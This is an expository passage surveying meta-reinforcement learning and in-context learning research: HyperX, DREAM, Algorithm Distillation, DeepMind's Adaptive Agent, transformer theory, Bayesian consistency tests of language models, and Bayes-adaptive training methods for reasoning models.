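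In the treasure hunt, HyperX learned to climb the mountain first, while VariBAD without the bonuses searched the grass instead. But the bonuses aren't always enough. In the SimBelief paper's comparison, HyperX had difficulty adapting on the simulated arm tasks, where rewards are extremely rare, as did VariBAD and RL².

While the bonuses last, HyperX doesn't optimise the Bayes-adaptive objective, and it may reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations that reveal nothing useful. Once the bonuses have faded, the objective is again the return over the whole trial, so the best possible result is the Bayes-optimal policy. Whether training reaches it depends on the policy the agent learned while the bonuses were active.

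### A separate objective for exploration

DREAM, which Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues introduced in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2021), breaks the dependence between exploration and exploitation by training them separately. During meta-training, an encoder receives a label identifying the current task and turns it into a short description z, and one policy learns to earn reward with z as an input. A penalty limits how much information z can contain, so z should keep only what helps this policy, such as the location of the goal, and drop irrelevant details such as the colour of the walls.

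Another policy learns to explore. Its reward at each step is the increase in how well a network can predict z from what the agent has seen:

log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before the step).

Climbing the mountain now earns a reward for revealing where the treasure is, even before the agent has learned to get there. The other policy learns to use the label to reach the treasure, even if the agent never climbs. At test time there is no label, so the agent explores for an episode, infers z from what it saw and passes z to the policy that learned to reach the treasure.

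Liu and colleagues tested this in a 3D environment with image observations, where a sign shows which object the agent should go to. DREAM learned to walk round a barrier to read the sign and then went to the right object. RL² and VariBAD, which have to learn both skills from the return, did not learn to read the sign.

DREAM needs task labels for training, and its design permanently leaves out part of the Bayesian trade-off. The return it maximises excludes the exploration episode, so its objective does not weigh the value of information against the reward lost in getting it. A Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring halfway through an episode, or never start if too little time is left to benefit. If every episode can earn the same, setting one aside for exploration reduces the achievable return by at most about 1% in a trial of 100 episodes, but the driver with three races on the same track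 could lose a third.

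## Transformers and language models that adapt in context

Many newer agents use a transformer instead of a recurrent network. As in RL², the weights stay fixed after training. The transformer takes the history itself as input and can use all of it to compute each output, rather than updating a memory state at each step. Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning.

### The history as memory

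A transformer reads its input through attention. At the current step, it gives every earlier step a weight and takes the weighted average of numbers computed from those steps. With coin tosses, this can replace counting. If each head contributes 1, each tail contributes 0 and all the weights are equal, the average is the share of heads so far. That share and the number of tosses together give the Laplace prediction. The network can recompute this at every toss, so it may contain nothing that corresponds to updating an earlier belief.

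The argument for Bayes-optimal behaviour carries over from recurrent agents to transformers, because it concerns only the best output after each history. The argument about memory doesn't carry over, because it relies on good performance forcing a recurrent network's memory state to keep the relevant parts of the belief. A transformer's input holds the whole history, so it contains the information in the belief even before training. The claim that the agent's memory contains this information is therefore trivial for the input and interesting only for the network's internal activations. The input also has a maximum length, and once a trial exceeds it, the network loses the oldest evidence, however informative it was.

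As with recurrent agents, how an ideal network uses the history depends on the training signal. Training it to maximize return produces the Bayes-optimal policy, whereas training it to imitate experts who know the task, as Lee and colleagues did, produces posterior sampling. The network can also be trained to imitate an agent that is still learning.

### Algorithm Distillation

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains a transformer on records of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm training on thousands of separate tasks. Each record runs from the algorithm's first episodes to its last, and the transformer learns to predict each action from the history before it. Because the recorded agent improves over time, accurate prediction requires the transformer to infer how good the agent has become and what it would do next.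 At test time, the transformer acts on a new task with its own history as input.

If the source algorithm chooses its actions from the same history that the transformer receives, the loss is lowest when the transformer copies that algorithm, even if a better one exists. In the two-pull example, a transformer trained on a source that always pulls arm B will also always pull B, and it earns 1.10 on average, although 1.108 is possible. So Algorithm Distillation need not produce a Bayes-optimal agent, even with perfect training and unlimited data.

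The main tests used dark rooms, where the agent knows its position but has to find an invisible goal, and a 3D water maze with image observations. In one room, the agent had to find a key and then a door. This room allows 6,561 tasks, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer nearly always solved the remaining tasks after some practice. It matched RL² in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in the water maze. It needed an input covering two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal strategy. A transformer trained only on recordings of experts failed to explore in most of these environments. This fits the earlier warning about treating one's own actions as an expert's, but expert recordings also contain few examples of searching, so the test does not separate the two causes.

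The transformer also learned faster than its source. In the dark rooms, 100 copies of the source agent had shared their experience, but Laskin and colleagues saved each copy's history separately, so each history shows an agent improving faster than its own experience would allow. Keeping only every tenth episode of a single agent's history had a similar effect. In both cases, the recorded actions depend on experience that is missing from the recorded history, so the transformer's ideal output is an average of the source's behavior over what that experience might have been, rather than an exact copy of the source. This average is closer to posterior sampling.

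A bandit test shows an advantage of not relying on the prior. The odd-numbered arms were usually better in training, and the even-numbered arms were usually better at test. Algorithm Distillation, with UCB as its source, did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² failed. UCB uses no prior information about which arms are better, so the change did not affect it. A Bayes-optimal agent would start with the odd-numbered arms, but it should be able to recover because the even-numbered arms were better in 5% of training cases. RL²'s failure therefore probably reflects both a misspecified prior and imperfect learning of rare cases.

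### Which algorithms a transformer can reproduce

In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) gave a theory that covers both Algorithm Distillation and the imitation of experts. They proved that a transformer trained to predict a teacher's actions approaches the average of what the teacher would do, given the history so far. This average is the source algorithm when that algorithm is the teacher, and posterior sampling when the teacher knows the task.

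For n training histories of T steps, their bound on the difference in total reward between the transformer and its target grows as

T² × √(R / n),

leaving out a factor for the size of the network and an error for targets that it cannot represent exactly. R measures how much the training histories differ from those that the target would produce. It equals 1 in Algorithm Distillation, where the two are the same. Suppose instead that the histories come from random play on five arms and the target always has one definite choice. Then R is 5ᵀ, almost ten million for ten pulls, and the guarantee needs n to grow in proportion. A poor source algorithm causes a different problem in Algorithm Distillation, because the copy will be poor however many histories there are.

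Lin and colleagues also constructed transformers that carry out LinUCB and Thompson sampling for bandits whose payouts depend linearly on known features, and UCB-VI, a relative of UCB, for small MDPs. The LinUCB transformer estimates the unknown coefficients by ridge regression, which its layers solve by successive steps of gradient descent. With a suitable penalty, the ridge estimate is the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior, so gradient steps can produce a Bayesian estimate here, as they can in MAML's linear case.

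These constructions prove that suitable weights exist. The training guarantee assumes that the optimiser finds the weights with the lowest loss, and a trained network may produce similar outputs in another way. The algorithms in these constructions also have low long-run regret but are not Bayes-optimal, so we cannot tell from the theory how well a transformer could approximate the solution of a BAMDP.

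### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) learns from return, so its ideal behaviour is Bayes-optimal for its training tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes it as RL² with a transformer for memory and a far larger set of tasks. The tasks take place in XLand, a simulated 3D world that the agent sees in first person. Hidden rules determine what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they touch. The agent has to discover these rules by experiment and use them to reach its goal. XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks.

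During training, each trial had one to six episodes. On more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks, the agent's score in the last episode rose with the number of episodes, and it kept improving up to 13 episodes. With only one episode, it did as well as an agent trained solely on single episodes, so learning to explore across episodes had not hurt its single-episode performance. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. A recurrent network of the same size without attention did not adapt.

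The researchers' most successful way of choosing training tasks was to keep an archive of those on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of what was possible, and train on them. Sampling uniformly from the whole pool worked much worse. On the Bayesian reading, the agent's prior is therefore the distribution of selected tasks, which changed as the agent improved. Besides maximizing return, the agent was trained to predict upcoming rewards and, for the first four billion steps, to imitate an earlier agent.

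No one can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for XLand, so the evidence that AdA approximates it is indirect. In example trials, the agent tried different combinations of objects, settled on one that worked and then repeated it more efficiently. Its failures are also consistent with a learned prior. AdA failed one task that people solved, in which one object had to be used as a tool to move another, and such tasks are extremely rare in XLand. But the scores count only the last episode, so they show whether the agent eventually found a good solution, not whether it gave up the right amount of reward to find it.

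Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger of two networks. The larger network seems to have overfitted the smaller pool.

### Few training tasks or many

Prediction problems allow a more exact study of this effect. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict a number y from eight input numbers after seeing at most 16 examples. Each task had its own eight coefficients, drawn from a Gaussian, and the observations contained noise with variance 0.25. Each training set had a fixed number of tasks, from a handful to about a million. There were no actions or rewards, so the results bear only indirectly on reinforcement learning.

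Two exact solutions serve as benchmarks. One is Bayesian with the list of training tasks as its prior. It weights each task on the list by

exp( −(sum of squared errors so far) / (2 × 0.25) )

and averages their coefficients. This gives the lowest possible training loss. The other is ridge regression, which is Bayesian for the full Gaussian distribution and so best on new tasks.

The list-based estimator and ridge regression can give very different estimates, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the training list contains only the slopes 0 and 2, and a new task has a slope of 1.2. After four observations at x = 1 with an average of 1.2, the list-based estimator gives odds of about 600 to 1 in favour of the slope 2 and estimates 2.00, while ridge regression estimates 1.13.

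With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the list-based estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more, they moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the list-based estimator. Further training on the same tasks brought the predictions closer to the list-based estimator below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. At the threshold, the networks had trained on each task about 4,000 times or more, so they had plenty of examples of each.

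Raventós and colleagues call the transformers' behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it does not match the prior defined by the training data. The transformers also have a higher training loss than the list-based estimator, so their behaviour does not contradict the theorem that the optimum of the log-loss is Bayesian. They stopped short of that optimum in a way that helped on new tasks. They also outperformed a version of the list-based estimator that replaced each task with a narrow Gaussian of the best possible width, so simply blurring the list does not explain their behaviour.

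### Simplicity against fit

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) propose in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that training can produce the solution with the higher loss because a network balances how well a strategy fits the data against how complex it is. They compared transformers with a memorising predictor, whose prior is the list of training tasks, and a generalising predictor, whose prior is the distribution those tasks came from. They used regression, a classification task and an urn task, where the network predicts the next ball from an urn of unknown composition.

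Their model gives the memorising predictor the log-odds

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. The complexity estimate comes from compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and a longer list takes more space. A third constant, β, sets how strongly complexity counts. The network's predicted output is then a mixture of the two predictors, weighted by these odds.

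Early in training, N is small, so the difference in complexity (ΔK) outweighs the difference in loss (ΔL) and the network generalises. Later, the difference in loss can outweigh the difference in complexity, and the network starts to memorise. More tasks delay this change because they make ΔK larger and ΔL smaller. If α were 0.5, halving ΔL would make the change take four times as much training.

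With only α, β and γ fitted to the networks, the model closely predicted their outputs over a wide range of training times and numbers of tasks, including combinations left out of the fit. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. Wider networks memorised more, which is consistent with the results from the Adaptive Agent's task pools.

The two groups disagree about networks trained on many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that such networks kept moving towards ridge regression, even after two million training steps with a small model. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising in their urn task even with many training tasks, so in their account the threshold depends on how long training lasts. Under their formula, this drift could also take practically forever when the two predictors give almost the same answers, which would make the dispute hard to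 settle by experiment.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian if we allow for a preference for simplicity. Their account describes how the network's strategy changes over training better than it describes inference within a sequence. A fully Bayesian learner would also shift weight to the generalising predictor after seeing draws that fit none of the training urns, but in their formula the weight depends only on the amount of training and the list of tasks. They tested the model on sequences from training tasks, where this difference matters least.

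### Testing language models for consistency

Language models also adapt to examples in their input, although nobody specified a task distribution for them. Hoppmann and Scholz note that large models increasingly show behaviour that researchers used to build in through special training, and that without precise measures it is hard to tell whether this is real meta-learning. Because the prior is unknown, researchers cannot calculate the correct posterior and compare the model's behaviour with it, but they can still test for consistency, as Chen and colleagues did with bandit transformers.

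Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used one of the same requirements, the martingale property, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* If a model is given 50 coin tosses and generates more before it predicts, its prediction should stay the same on average. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, up to GPT-4, and compared them with a reference Bayesian model.

Most models passed when they continued the 50 tosses with 25 of their own, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 tosses. With numbers from a Gaussian, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with written records of symptoms and diseases. In some models, uncertainty shrank too slowly as data were added, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident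 when it had few observations.

Long continuations are a harsh test because each generated toss is another chance for the model to go wrong. If that chance is 1% per toss, the model has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once over 25 tosses and a 63% chance over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations and discounted outliers.

A more basic objection is that the property holds only if the order of the data carries no information. Ordinary text is full of trends and patterns, so a model that was perfectly Bayesian for its training text might reasonably assign some probability to a pattern in a list of tosses. The failures show that these models do not treat the tosses as independent draws from one unknown coin, but they do not show that the models are not Bayesian under any prior. Chen and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, since their transformers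 had trained only on bandits. The language models that Falck and colleagues tested are also several generations old.

### Bayes-adaptive training for reasoning

Some researchers have built the Bayes-adaptive objective into the training of language models. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain why a model solving a mathematics problem should ever go back and try another approach. As in Ghosh and colleagues' clothing example, training on a fixed set of problems rewards memorised answers, and a model that has memorised the answer has no reason to reconsider it. The model is uncertain, however, on a new problem.

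Their method, BARL, has the model propose several candidate answers during training and treats each as a hypothesis about which task it is in. A reasoning step earns a reward equal to the rise in the model's probability of giving the correct answer. Each hypothesis predicts its own reward, as if its answer were the correct one. After each step, the weight of a hypothesis is

the model's current probability for that answer × exp( −β × |actual reward − predicted reward| ), with one such exponential factor for every step so far.

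Suppose the model considers two candidate answers, 12 and 15, equally probable. It then takes a step that should earn 0.4 if 12 is correct and nothing if 15 is correct, and the step earns nothing. With β = 5, the odds of 12 against 15 fall to about 1 to 7. Training then values each step by its average return across the candidate answers, weighted by their updated probabilities, so a step can be worthwhile because it tests a plausible answer.

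Zhang and colleagues prove that adapting can raise return exponentially. With 1,024 equally likely answers, a policy that cannot respond to failed attempts succeeds once in 1,024 tries, while one that rules out each failed answer always succeeds eventually. However, the proof assumes a reward signal after each attempt. The model gets none in the mathematics tests, so it must have learned to judge its progress from its own text. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also train a language model to respond to failed attempts, because those attempts remain in its input.

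In a toy test, the model earned a reward for repeating a certain symbol exactly three times, and the test symbols differed from the training symbols. A model trained the ordinary way memorised the old symbols and failed, while one trained with BARL learned to try the possibilities and rule them out. On mathematics benchmarks, with three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, BARL scored higher than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, and used up to 50% fewer tokens. BARL also used up to 39% fewer tokens than a method with the same kind of progress reward but no hypotheses, which is the more informative comparison. Models that reflected more often were not consistently better, so the gain seems to come from better-chosen attempts.

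These results are stronger evidence for the training method than for the claim that the model tracks a posterior. The weights depend on β, which the designer chooses, and on the model's confidence, which may be badly calibrated. A direct test of the claim would compare the weights with how often each candidate is correct.

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) also treats mathematics problems as tasks in the meta-RL sense. The model produces one long stream of text for each problem, and a reward function checks whether the final answer is correct. The text before the answer can therefore serve as adaptation, like the early episodes of a trial. With this reward alone, wrong turns don't lower the reward unless they use up the space for an answer. The incentive to explore is therefore closer to that of the RL² variant that ignores early rewards than to the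 full Bayes-adaptive trade-off.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) uses a method called LaMer to train language models that act in text environments over many turns. The training covers many similar environments so that the model learns to use earlier experience in its input. On the game Minesweeper, LaMer had a higher success rate than ordinary reinforcement learning and kept more of the original model's variety of behaviour. The paper presents this as a better balance between exploration and exploitation, but variety is a weak sign of good exploration, since even the Bayes-optimal agent in the two-pull example always starts with arm A. Minesweeper would allow a more direct test, because on a small board a program can list every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers and calculate how risky each move is.
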